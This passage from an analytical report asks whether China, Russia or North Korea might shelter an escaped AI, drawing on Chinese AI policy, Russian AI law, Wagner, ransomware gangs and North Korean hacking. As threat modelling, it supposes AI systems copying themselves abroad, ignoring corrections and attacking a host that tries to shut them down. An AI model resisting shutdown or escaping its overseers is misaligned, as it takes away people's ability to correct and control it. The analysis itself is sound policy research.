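- **Social governance.** Opaque algorithms and poisoned data may amplify prejudice, and it is hard to say who is responsible for an automated decision.
- **War.** AI is changing from a supporting player into a key one, and whoever uses it to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative.

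None of the six is an AI acting for itself. Chen's remark about automated decisions comes closest, but he was discussing who is responsible for a mistake. The Ministry of State Security may still fear a runaway AI, since a minister writing for officials may have put familiar enemies first. The day after his article appeared, the CAC released the new framework, in which loss of control is a core risk.

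Chen's fears could lead China either to host an escaped American model or to reject it. A security service worried about American hacking models would want something to match them, and an escaped American model might serve that purpose. The service would also suspect that the model was an American trap. Suspicion looks more likely to prevail, judging by this article, because Chen sees foreign involvement in most of the risks he lists. An AI from abroad would have to persuade his ministry both that nobody still controlled it and that its independence was good for China.

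In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, Halter (2026) introduces a French translation of the article and notes that Chinese leaders have said little about AI development running out of control. In Halter's reading, they worry mainly about the Party's control of politics. This fairly describes Chen's list, but it gives too little weight to the frameworks and to some of what Xi Jinping has said.

### Human control in Xi's speeches

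Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were still loose and before the public knew whose they were. Xi (2026) called for AI to be a "trusted tool for humanity" and "always under human control", and for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it there. He also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) says the aim is to develop AI safely, not to shackle it, and repeats Xi's line about making timely improvements to measures against loss of control.

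If Chinese leaders mean this phrase literally, they would have to abandon it to host an uncontrolled AI. The phrase has spread widely through the political system. Zhang (2026) quoted it in *People's Daily* on 1 December, in *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, and listed loss of control over AI systems among the risks. Zhang, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences, wants continuous monitoring of high-risk systems, records that auditors can check, and humans ready to step in, from a model's development to its retirement. An official who opposed sheltering a runaway AI could quote the leader, which strengthens an argument considerably in Chinese politics.

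But the phrase leaves room for self-deception. People's Daily's *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”* (2026) expands on Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse. It says that the horse does not choose its own direction and that AI has no consciousness, so whether AI does good or harm depends on who uses it and for what. It later warns that without reins the horse may become too wild for humans to ride. These two ideas are in tension. Officials who believed the first might assume that, since a tool has to belong to somebody, any AI working for China was under Chinese control.

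The term "human control" also doesn't specify which humans. To the Party, it presumably means control by people who answer to the Party. Chinese leaders therefore have a further reason to reject an AI that answers to nobody, but they might tolerate an agent that safety engineers considered out of control, as long as a trusted official believed he could command it.

### The talks with the United States

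China has repeated its language on human control in talks with Washington. In 2024, Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. In May 2026, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to open government talks on AI. After a second summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

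The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

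Such promises may not restrain China much. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that Beijing had used talks under Biden mainly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent diplomats with no technical expertise. Hürriyet Daily News quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who considers China unwilling to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety. Both judgements are American, and Chinese officials could make similar complaints about Washington.

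Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that a leader's endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models and follow up on decisions.

A channel might still be useful in the first days after an escape. The American government could tell Beijing what the AI was, what it had done and which Chinese servers it seemed to be using. Chinese leaders could then no longer claim ignorance, and would have to choose between shutting the AI down and hosting it. But if relations were poor, they might take the warning as a sign of how much Washington wanted the AI back. Shulman's argument about lagging powers depends on this kind of distrust.

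### AI Plus and the growing use of agents

The Chinese government wants to use AI widely, which is the strongest evidence against simply predicting that it would refuse to host an AI it cannot control. Its AI Plus programme, which the State Council set out in 2025, aims to spread AI through the economy, the state and everyday life. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists the programme's six areas as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Governance includes public safety, disaster response and law enforcement. Even Chen, in Cowhig's translation of the same article, calls for treating innovation as "the primary driving force" and security as the baseline.

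None of this requires AI that people cannot control. Officials want systems that follow their instructions, as did the police forces that bought facial recognition after unrest. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should rely on its own technology and concentrate on practical applications, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). Hosting a foreign AI of unknown loyalty would fit poorly with that policy of self-reliance.

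AI Plus could gradually make hosting more likely, because the more work ministries, ports and power companies give to agents, the more damage a sudden shutdown would do. Suppose engineers discovered that an agent running part of the electricity grid had copied itself and sometimes ignored corrections. The safe response would be to switch it off at once, but a provincial leader whose hospitals depended on that grid might ask for a month to prepare, then for another. If he knew what the engineers had found and left the agent running, his government would have become a host without deciding in principle to accept an uncontrolled AI.

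### Giving up control of open-weight models

China has already accepted one kind of permanent loss of control by letting companies publish powerful models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day, Xi urged the conference in Shanghai to encourage open source while also warning of AI's risks, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) points out. TC260 acknowledges in its framework that users can remove the safeguards from an open model and that the developer can't repair every copy.

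Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not regard the open release of K3 and two other leading models as an unacceptable risk. It suggests that open models have brought China users, influence and goodwill abroad, particularly while American companies kept theirs closed. So Beijing will trade some control over AI for an advantage over the United States, and the argument that it would host an AI it cannot control depends on that willingness.

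But the control Beijing gave up was mostly over what other people did with the models, and Chinese ministries can still switch off their own copies. China also has less need of an uncontrolled AI because it has good models of its own. The Wire China reports that K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on one widely followed coding leaderboard within a day. K3 was far behind in the joint British and American hacking evaluation, so if Beijing were tempted by an escaped American model, it would probably be for hacking.

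Officials have also begun to worry about the consequences of this policy. Nine days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. The options went as far as banning public release. In October, China introduced export controls on AI, which Concordia described as "not the end of open weight".

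### Military demand

The armed forces have the most obvious reason to tolerate autonomy. Bengio's point that freer agents may be stronger in cyberwar applies to them because Chen expects AI to fight AI. Chen draws his military examples from the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI helped to combine intelligence, identify targets and support decisions. He describes this as a danger to China, but a general could easily read it as a list of capabilities to acquire.

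China's diplomats have been more cautious. Its deputy representative at the United Nations urged governments in September to be careful with military AI, to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, The Straits Times reports. Armies also tend to dislike weapons that may not obey. But they are likely to face pressure to give an agent more freedom in small steps, each of which a commander can defend, and they could end up with a system that nobody can reliably recall. That would resemble the drift in a power company more than a bargain with an AI from abroad, but military secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to object.

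### When controls loosen

In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describe a cycle in Chinese AI policy. Leaders tighten control over AI companies when they feel confident about China's technology and economy, and loosen it to help the companies catch up when they feel that China is behind.

Chinese regulators softened the Interim Measures before issuing them. The CAC published a draft in April 2023, a few months after Chinese leaders had seen from ChatGPT how far ahead American companies were. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", which no language model could guarantee. The final version, published in July, calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also added the explicit exemption for organisations that don't serve the public. These changes are part of the reason a state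 laboratory can now run an agent outside the content rules.

Events in 2026 fit the other half of the cycle, though they don't test it well. Chinese models improved, and policy became stricter. In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, Schaefer, the Trivium partner who disagreed with Tegmark, mentions tighter regulation and a willingness to slow model releases. In her view, Beijing sees a decade-long contest over whose technology the developing world uses and who sets the rules, and a government that patient can accept delays to a model. But the models had also become more dangerous, and American hacking systems had alarmed Chinese officials. Leaders might have tightened the rules for those reasons even if they had felt less confident.

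If Singer and Sheehan are right, China's current rules are a poor guide to what it would do after falling far behind, which is also when an uncontrolled AI would be most useful to it. Suppose American companies automated their research and pulled years ahead, while export controls kept China short of chips. China's leaders might then see the limits in the present guidance on agents as dispensable, and the text already makes "innovation" the first priority.

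The cycle has had limits, however. When regulators softened the draft in 2023, they loosened the accuracy requirement, which was inconvenient for companies, but kept the duty to uphold core socialist values, which protected the Party. Whether Chinese leaders would relax human control in a crisis therefore depends on whether they see it as an inconvenience for companies or as protection for the Party. Xi's speeches and the frameworks suggest that they are coming to see it as protection for the Party, and for humanity as well. Chen's article suggests that his ministry still thinks first about the people behind the machine, so its officials might mistake an AI with nobody behind it for a foreign plot or an ordinary tool that China could learn to use.

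China would probably refuse an offer from an unknown AI in normal times, because it has good models of its own, many officials who could object, and a leader who has publicly committed to human control. A home-grown agent that had slowly become uncontrollable would be harder to switch off. Doing so would mean giving up a Chinese achievement, perhaps in the middle of an AI race, and the people best placed to recognise the danger would be those who had built the agent.

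## Russia: chatbot rules at home and reliance on armed groups it could lose control of

Russia polices chatbot output less thoroughly than China does, but it has more experience of relying on armed groups and hackers it did not fully control. Because Russia is a personalist regime, Vladimir Putin would probably need fewer people's agreement to host an uncontrolled AI than China's leaders would. He might also have more use for one, since Russia's own AI models are weaker than China's.

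### The 2026 law and traditional values

Putin signed Russia's first AI law in July 2026 (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) describes a framework of only 13 articles that leaves much of the detail to later decrees. The law covers general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters and creates two privileged categories. A "sovereign" model comes entirely from a Russian developer, while a "national" model also needs a Russian developer but may contain foreign parts under an open licence. This allowance matters because, as the law firm Denuo points out, Russian businesses often build on Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

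Models in both categories must run in Russian-owned data centres inside the country and comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". These values, which Putin listed in a 2022 decree, include patriotism, a strong family and historical memory.

An earlier draft was stricter. It would have made operators test their systems for illegal uses and created a class of "trusted" models that federal security bodies would check, according to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*. Officials planned to require trusted models in government and critical infrastructure, but Meduza (2026) reports that they dropped the category in June. They also decided against banning foreign models, according to Izvestia's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026).

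The values test is voluntary. A developer who passes can get state support and bid for government contracts, as BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026) explains. The digital ministry was still drafting the procedure on 30 November, when TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reported that the text was on a government website. According to SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), the authorities have not yet set any penalties.

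| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Before a public launch | Security assessment and registration, if the service could sway opinion | No general registration under the AI law |
| Test of political values | Part of the review before launch | Only for models seeking sovereign or national status |
| Foreign models | The regulator can have them blocked | Legal, but from March 2027 the government can reserve some uses for Russian models |
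| Systems already in use | Must keep to the content rules | May keep foreign models until September 2032, if the data stay in Russia |

A Russian company can therefore launch a chatbot without first proving that the chatbot respects traditional values. But since March 2022, people who spread what the state considers false information about the army have risked up to 15 years in prison, and a company whose chatbot contradicted the official account of the war could expect trouble.

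Very little of this is about keeping AI under human control. The abandoned checks on "trusted" models came closest, but the bodies in charge of them deal with information security and would probably have looked first for leaks and foreign back doors. The law's definition covers models that make decisions or predictions for objectives defined by a human, so a lawyer could argue that the law doesn't apply to an AI that has begun to set its own objectives. A security service that wanted to keep such an AI would hardly need that argument, but the definition suggests that the drafters weren't thinking about loss of control.

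Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the demand for traditional values in AI to Russian military writing, which has treated the formation of values and identity as a battlefield since at least 2014. If that is right, the Kremlin sees chatbot rules as part of national defence. But the rules protect against ideas, so an AI agent that broke into foreign ministries and never spoke to a Russian citizen would not break them.

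Much of the pressure on foreign services comes from abroad. Industry representatives quoted in ComNews' *До 90% владельцев аккаунтов Claude из России могли потерять доступ к сервису* (2026) say Anthropic's new rules may have cut off up to 90 per cent of Russian Claude accounts by November 2026. BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT website stopped opening in Russia for several hours in September, with connections failing before reaching OpenAI's servers. Russian companies have turned to grey-market resellers, a trade that barely existed at the end of 2025, according to CNews' *Российский бизнес тратит 100-150 миллионов в месяц на «серый» доступ* (2026).

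So Russia has demand for the best American models that an escaped one might meet. Chinese open-weight models already meet part of this demand, and unlike an escaped model, their users can shut them down.

### How Russian chatbots answer questions about the war

Ihor Samokhodskyi, founder of the Policy Genome project, tested six chatbots on seven Russian disinformation narratives, such as the claim that Russia's opponents staged the Bucha massacre. He asked each question in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and two independent evaluators scored the 126 answers, according to Res Publica.

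Alice, the assistant made by the Russian technology company Yandex, endorsed the Kremlin's position in six of its seven Russian answers (86 per cent). In English it refused to answer 86 per cent of the questions, Samokhodskyi reports in *I tested Russia's AI*. In Ukrainian it mostly refused or repeated the Kremlin's line. China's DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in two of its seven Russian answers (29 per cent). The four American chatbots endorsed none of it, though they sometimes treated established facts as matters of opinion.

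Alice was asked only seven questions per language, so a single answer changes the result by 14 percentage points and the exact figures are only a rough guide. But the difference between its Russian and English answers is too large to dismiss just because there were so few questions.

Asked in English during the audit whether the Bucha massacre was staged, Yandex's chatbot Alice began with a factually correct reply, then replaced it with a statement that it could not respond (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *Russia's war in Ukraine*). This suggests that Yandex has a separate filter that checks what the model has written. Samokhodskyi's article calls Russia's use of AI a "cognitive weapon", which goes further than the audit. *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* states that the audit did not aim to prove intent or infer causality.

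A much larger study found a similar pattern. For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages and analysed 156,486 answers. Only 3.3 per cent of the answers were refusals, but Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, most often about people born in Russia. Many of their refusals used identical wording, which Noels and colleagues take as a sign of a filter outside the model. Some of the other refusals may reflect a real lack of knowledge, since the study also counted answers in which a model said it had never heard of the politician.

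Such filters can be crude. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) found that the Russian image generator Kandinsky blocked 49 per cent of prompts about the war, including some that used the Kremlin's own language to ask for images of Russia's "liberation" of Ukrainian cities. Officials have also complained about unanswered questions. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" in 2024 for dodging political questions. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reported that Valery Fadeyev, the head of the presidential human rights council, was outraged that voice assistants wouldn't say who Donbas belonged to.

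Without the filter, Russian models seem much less likely to follow the government's line. A LessWrong user called iva asked a downloadable version of GigaChat 21 sensitive questions in Russian. It refused to answer three and gave pro-Russian answers to three. In a similar test in Chinese, China's Qwen gave 19 answers biased towards the Communist Party. This was a quick check that relied on another AI to judge the answers. But *Friend or Foe?* (2026) also found that, of four open models built on the same base, the Russian-oriented one rejected Russian disinformation most strongly.

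If Harari's imagined chatbot called the invasion a war, Yandex could delete the sentence before it reached the reader, without intimidating or even retraining the chatbot. This works only while everything the AI does passes through a channel the company owns. An agent with its own network connection could bypass that channel.

### What the state gained from Wagner

The Wagner Group, a private army, is the closest human parallel to an agent that a state supports but cannot command. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a St Petersburg businessman who got rich from state catering contracts, ran it with Dmitry Utkin, a former special forces officer. Prigozhin said he founded it in May 2014, when Russia was backing separatists in eastern Ukraine.

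Wagner later fought for Bashar al-Assad in Syria and for the warlord Khalifa Haftar in Libya. It guarded the government of the Central African Republic and, from late 2021, worked for the military rulers of Mali. Moscow gained influence in these countries without sending many regular troops, while companies linked to Prigozhin gained access to gold, diamonds and oil.

Wagner became most valuable in Ukraine after Russia's initial plan to take Kyiv failed in 2022. The army was short of infantry, and Putin did not want to call up civilians. Prigozhin toured prisons and offered convicts a pardon for six months at the front. In December 2022 the White House estimated Wagner had 50,000 fighters in Ukraine, of whom 40,000 were convicts. They did most of the assault fighting in Bakhmut, which Prigozhin declared captured in May 2023. He said about 20,000 of his men had died there.

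That sequence fits gambling for resurrection fairly well. The Kremlin relied on Wagner most when the war was going badly, and let one man build a larger army than it would likely have tolerated in peacetime.

The state kept Wagner deniable by never legalizing it. Russian law forbids mercenary activity and has no category for private military companies, so officials could say there was nothing to discuss. In December 2018 Putin said that such companies could pursue their business interests anywhere in the world if they did not break Russian law. Prigozhin denied any connection with Wagner until September 2022.

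In February 2018, deniability let Russia and the United States avoid treating a battle in eastern Syria as a clash between nuclear powers. Wagner fighters had joined an attack on a base where American soldiers were stationed. The Americans called the Russian military, which said it had no forces there. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the attackers. Estimates of the Russian dead run from about a dozen to several hundred.

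Russia could deny involvement with an AI more easily than with Wagner, because there would be no dead fighters to identify as Russian. If nobody controlled the AI, the Kremlin could truthfully deny commanding it. Its victims might still hold Russia responsible for sheltering it. The United States attacked Afghanistan in 2001 because the Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda, without claiming that the Taliban had ordered the attacks of 11 September.

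For most of its existence, however, Wagner was under the state's control. It trained beside a military intelligence brigade in southern Russia and depended on the defence ministry for heavy weapons and transport. After the mutiny, Putin said that the state had fully funded Wagner and had spent over 86 billion roubles on its pay and bonuses in the year to May 2023. He had good reason to think that a force so dependent on him would obey. Wagner is therefore better evidence that a regime can lose control of something it relies on than that it would knowingly take in something it already cannot control.

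### The mutiny of June 2023

The break began when the Defence Ministry tried to restore control. Prigozhin had spent months accusing Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of withholding ammunition from his men. On 10 June 2023 Shoigu ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July. Prigozhin refused, and Putin sided with the ministry.

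On 23 June Prigozhin claimed that the army had attacked one of his camps and announced a "march for justice". By the next morning his men held the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don, from which Russia was running much of the war. A column drove north and, by his account, came within 200 kilometres of Moscow. It met little resistance on the ground, though it shot down several helicopters and a command aircraft. Putin called the revolt treason in a televised address.

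That evening Prigozhin turned back under a deal arranged by the president of Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko. Investigators would drop the charges, he would go to Belarus, and his men could join him, go home or sign with the ministry.

Egorov and Sonin's model of disloyal advisers helps explain the timing. Prigozhin led the challenge himself instead of joining someone else's, but he faced the same kind of choice. With the invented values used earlier, an adviser rebels only if he thinks the chance of success is above 0.6. If an order to surrender his army cut the value of loyalty from 2 to −5, that threshold would drop to 0.25. A rebellion that seemed foolish to Prigozhin in May could therefore have seemed worth trying in June, although his chances had not improved.

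An AI might reason the same way about a shutdown. A host that let an uncontrolled AI work without interference might see no hostility from it for years, then provoke an attack by trying to take control of it. The host would also be in a weaker position by then if, like Putin, it had let the other side grow.

Russia's measures against coups did not stop the march. The country has a national guard and a powerful security service, both separate from the army, but much of Russia's fighting strength was in Ukraine, and few troops at home tried to block the road. Prigozhin seems to have stopped because no important general or official joined him. Fear may also have influenced him. The Telegraph, citing British security sources, reported that Russian intelligence had threatened to harm the families of Wagner's leaders.

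### Two months of tolerance, then punishment

For the next two months Putin tolerated a man who had led an armed revolt against his government. He received Prigozhin and his commanders in the Kremlin on 29 June. Prigozhin moved around Russia and later appeared in a video apparently filmed in Africa. This period is the part of the episode that most resembles hosting an AI the regime cannot control. The Kremlin presumably needed time to take over Prigozhin's African contracts and disarm his men, and it may have wanted to avoid a second confrontation.

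On 23 August Prigozhin's private jet crashed north-west of Moscow, killing all ten people on board, including him and Utkin. American officials believed a deliberate explosion had brought it down. The Kremlin denied involvement, and Putin later suggested that hand grenades had gone off inside the plane.

Two days after the crash, Putin ordered members of volunteer units to swear an oath to the state. Wagner had already handed over its heavy weapons. Many of its men signed new contracts, some with the national guard, and the defence ministry set up an Africa Corps to replace the group abroad. Wagner announced in June 2025 that it was leaving Mali, and the Africa Corps stayed.

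Each of these measures relied on something that people have and software may lack. The death of two leaders crippled Wagner because its patronage and loyalties depended on them. Destroying two copies of an AI that has a thousand would not cripple it in the same way. Wagner's fighters could move to a new employer because most of them wanted pay, a pardon or a safe retirement more than they wanted to fight Putin. A copied model keeps its goals whoever owns the computer it runs on, and engineers could not reliably retrain an uncontrolled one.

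A slow response might also let an AI escape the state's control. Prigozhin spent the two months between his mutiny and his death travelling and recording videos, but an AI could use that time to place copies of itself in other countries.

The oath and the Africa Corps both suggest that Putin may well have concluded he should never again allow an armed force outside the state's chain of command. If so, he would be more likely to refuse an AI, at least one that was openly independent from the start. That lesson might protect him less from an AI that began as a useful contractor paid by the state, as Wagner did.

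### Hackers who spare Russian targets

Russia has less control over cybercriminals, and its relationship with them has lasted longer. Gangs based in the country break into foreign companies, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. Many of their programs check a computer's language settings and stop if they find Russian or another language of the former Soviet Union. The gangs don't formally answer to the state, but they avoid attacking its citizens, and the police usually don't pursue them.

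Sometimes the state also gets criminal hackers to work for it. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the Federal Security Service (FSB) with directing and paying criminal hackers who had stolen data from at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was already wanted in the United States, and prosecutors said the officers had used him instead of arresting him. The US Treasury said in 2021 that the FSB "cultivates and co-opts" criminal hackers.

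The state can also withdraw its protection. In January 2022, after pressure from the United States, the FSB arrested 14 alleged members of REvil, one of the most damaging gangs, and released film of the raids. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, ending most cooperation with Washington, and those prosecuted faced comparatively minor charges involving stolen bank cards. Even so, other gangs could see from the arrests that they needed the state's permission to operate.

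This arrangement is closer to hosting an AI than the one with Wagner was. An uncontrolled AI would want protection from foreign police, among other things, and Russia knowingly gives that protection to hackers who choose most of their own targets. An AI could promise to leave Russian computers alone, as the hackers do in return for protection, and for a while officials could check whether it kept its promise.

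But a hacker in Moscow has a body, a flat and usually a family. He can't safely leave Russia because he may be arrested on an American warrant if he travels, so he depends on the FSB more than an AI with copies abroad would. A gang is also much weaker than the state that shelters it. The FSB could be careless about REvil because nothing REvil did could have brought down Putin.

If Russia ever hosted an uncontrolled AI, the decision might begin with an intelligence officer who protected a useful hacking agent and assumed he could end the arrangement whenever he liked. His superiors might learn that the agent was an uncontrolled AI only after they depended on its results.

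### Perimeter and the officers in the bunker

Perimeter, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, is better evidence of how far Russian leaders would trust a machine than Wagner or the hackers, who are people. Its designers wanted to guarantee a response even if an American strike killed the leadership. The system, also known as the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command systems, later described how it operated:

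1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system and so gives provisional permission for a launch.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as radiation, shocks in the ground and changes in air pressure.
3. The system checks whether its links to the general staff still work. If they do, it leaves the decision with the commanders.
4. If the links are dead, authority passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
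5. If those officers decide to retaliate, they launch command rockets, which fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

In this account, people carry out the first and last steps. The journalist David Hoffman reports in a history of the late arms race that the Soviets considered and rejected a fully automatic version. Yarynich thought the semi-automatic version made war less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate would feel less pressure to launch at the first ambiguous warning.

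The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Russia has since modernised its nuclear forces, and public evidence does not establish whether officers still make the final decision or how much the machine does before they are involved.

The system hands over authority only after the leaders are probably dead. A dictator risks little power by building it, since it cannot overthrow him while he is alive and in contact with his generals. It also follows fixed rules and can't acquire computers or revise its purpose. Soviet leaders still kept officers in the bunker, which is modest evidence that an authoritarian regime would refuse to host an AI it cannot control. But they were deciding whether to trust a machine with nuclear war, and their successors might be less careful about an AI that offered to steal blueprints.

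### Drones that choose targets, and votes at the United Nations

Electronic jamming has given both sides in Ukraine a reason to automate their drones. Jamming can cut the radio link that most attack drones need to a pilot, and a drone that can finish its attack without that link is much harder to stop. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that Russia was using a drone called the V2U, which could search for and select targets with AI. It carried a small computer built around an American Nvidia processor. The report comes from Russia's enemy, and outsiders cannot easily tell how often such drones choose targets without human help.

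A weapon that chooses targets within its orders is still under human control. Officers decide where to send the V2U, when to launch it and what its software should look for. They may be unable to recall it once the link is lost, just as gunners cannot recall a shell, but its flight lasts hours at most and they can decide not to launch the next one. If it hits the wrong vehicle, engineers can change the program. Even under this control, the V2U may be unlawful or dangerous to civilians.

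Russia has opposed United Nations efforts to negotiate about lethal autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on them by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, India and Mali voted against it, and China and North Korea abstained. A second resolution, which set up consultations in New York, passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. North Korea joined Russia and Belarus in voting against it, but China did not.

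These votes are weak evidence of whether a government would host an AI it cannot control. Neither resolution was binding or concerned an AI that had escaped its owners. A government might vote no because it wants the weapons or because it prefers another forum. Russia argues for keeping the subject in Geneva, where a group of experts works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Some of the governments that voted no were not authoritarian, including India in 2023 and the United States in 2025.

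In a 2022 paper in Geneva, Russia argued that each state should decide how to keep control of its autonomous weapons, and that direct control by an operator was only one option. The paper listed other methods, including allowing an operator or a higher-level control system to step in and deactivate the weapon. So even while resisting outside limits, Russian diplomats assumed that their own side would be able to switch the weapon off.

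## North Korea: whether isolation keeps an AI out or hides it

China and Russia censor an internet that most of their people use, while North Korea keeps nearly everyone off it. An AI agent that depends on network access would seem to have little to gain there. But foreign governments would struggle to find one inside the country, and Kim Jong Un could decide to host it without having to consult anyone.

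### The closed network

Most North Koreans have never used the internet, according to *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026), an article on 38 North, the Stimson Center think tank's website about the country. They can use Kwangmyong, a national intranet of approved sites, from a smartphone or desktop computer. The security company Recorded Future (2024) describes it as completely separate from the wider internet. Kwangmyong uses private addresses, like those a home router gives to devices, so a computer abroad can't contact a machine on it directly.

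North Korea has 6 to 7 million mobile lines, and a signal reaches an estimated 94 per cent of the population. But the phones can't make or receive foreign calls, and most services require a national network ID to sign on. 38 North also describes a wired radio network, supposedly with a receiver in every house, which carries messages the state considers too sensitive to broadcast over the air.

North Korean devices also keep records on their owners. Red Star, the state's own computer operating system, adds a hidden mark to documents and pictures, which lets the police work out whose machines a file has passed through. Approved phones periodically take screenshots that the owner can't delete, and they reject files that lack a government signature.

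North Korean hackers, scientists, military officers, state agencies and members of the elite use the global internet under heavy supervision, according to Xataka On's *North Korea Lost Internet Access This Weekend. The Question Remains*. Outsiders can only guess how many people have this access. The country has only two fibre links abroad. One runs through China Unicom, and the Russian company TransTeleCom opened the other, through Russia, in October 2017 (Fortune, 2017). When the Chinese link was the only one, Aben counted 1,024 internet addresses for the whole country. North Korea still has the same 1,024, while South Korea has more than 100 million. The number understates how many North Koreans are online, because many machines can share an address and the state's hackers often use foreign ones.

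North Korea's domestic network is supposed to have no cable connecting it to the internet. For a regime that wanted to use an AI abroad and keep it away from its own people, that would be a better barrier than a firewall, which inspects traffic and can miss some. Even so, the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick. North Korean officials who work on both networks could carry an AI across in the same way, perhaps without knowing it.

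### Hackers and IT workers on the open internet

The regime makes exceptions to its isolation when they bring in money. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 countries that tracks North Korea's evasion of UN sanctions, found that North Korean hackers stole $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion from one exchange, Bybit, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The American government later put the 2025 total above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). In September 2026, thieves took $351.6 million from another exchange, Bitget, whose head said North Koreans were probably responsible (Reddy (2026), in *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange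 Bitget*).

Other North Koreans hold remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. The state sends some of them abroad, mostly to China but also to Russia, Laos, Cambodia and four African countries, according to The Express Tribune's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN curbs* (2025). It also has IT centres at home, in Rason, Sinuiju and Pyongyang. A worker typically earns $3,500 to $10,000 a month, according to 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), and much of the money goes to bodies that develop weapons or build infrastructure. United Nations experts have estimated the workers' total earnings at $250 million to $600 million a year.

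Defectors and the American government say the state makes these people live and work in groups under minders and meet earnings quotas, and that if they run away, it can punish the close relatives they left at home.

The North Korean regime lets very capable people work where it can't watch everything they do. It trusts them partly because it has their families within reach, and it would have no such leverage over an AI. Its revenue quotas are more worrying, because they measure how much money comes in but not how it was obtained. An officer who met his quota with the help of an AI agent would have little reason to tell his superiors that the agent sometimes didn't follow his instructions.

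An AI could be worth a lot to such an organisation. At the monitoring team's rates, a thousand agents each doing one remote job would bring in between $42 million and $120 million a year. Stealing pays far better, so the regime would probably value an AI more for theft than for programming.

North Korea could also help the AI launder stolen cryptocurrency, which is hard to spend. In 2024, people who were probably North Korean IT workers stole $62.5 million from a game called Munchables and then struggled to move it, according to 38 North. The country's specialist hacking units are much better at laundering, and use shell companies, brokers and borrowed bank accounts in many countries. An AI that could break into an exchange might still need their help to buy chips with the proceeds.

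### The AI that North Korea already runs

Kimsuky, a hacking group under North Korea's military intelligence agency, runs open-weight models itself. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians reported finding Ollama, GPT4All and Msty on servers that the group used to control its attacks. All three programs can run a model without sending anything to an outside AI company. Genians found a key that Ollama creates when it is first launched, so the group had launched the program. Kimsuky had also set up GPT4All to answer questions from a collection of documents, which would help spies search the material they steal.

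The group had also collected software for building AI agents and many Korean-language tutorials. Genians places the group at a stage of "research and knowledge acquisition" and found no sign that it was training models. The group's members still used ChatGPT, translating their questions into English first.

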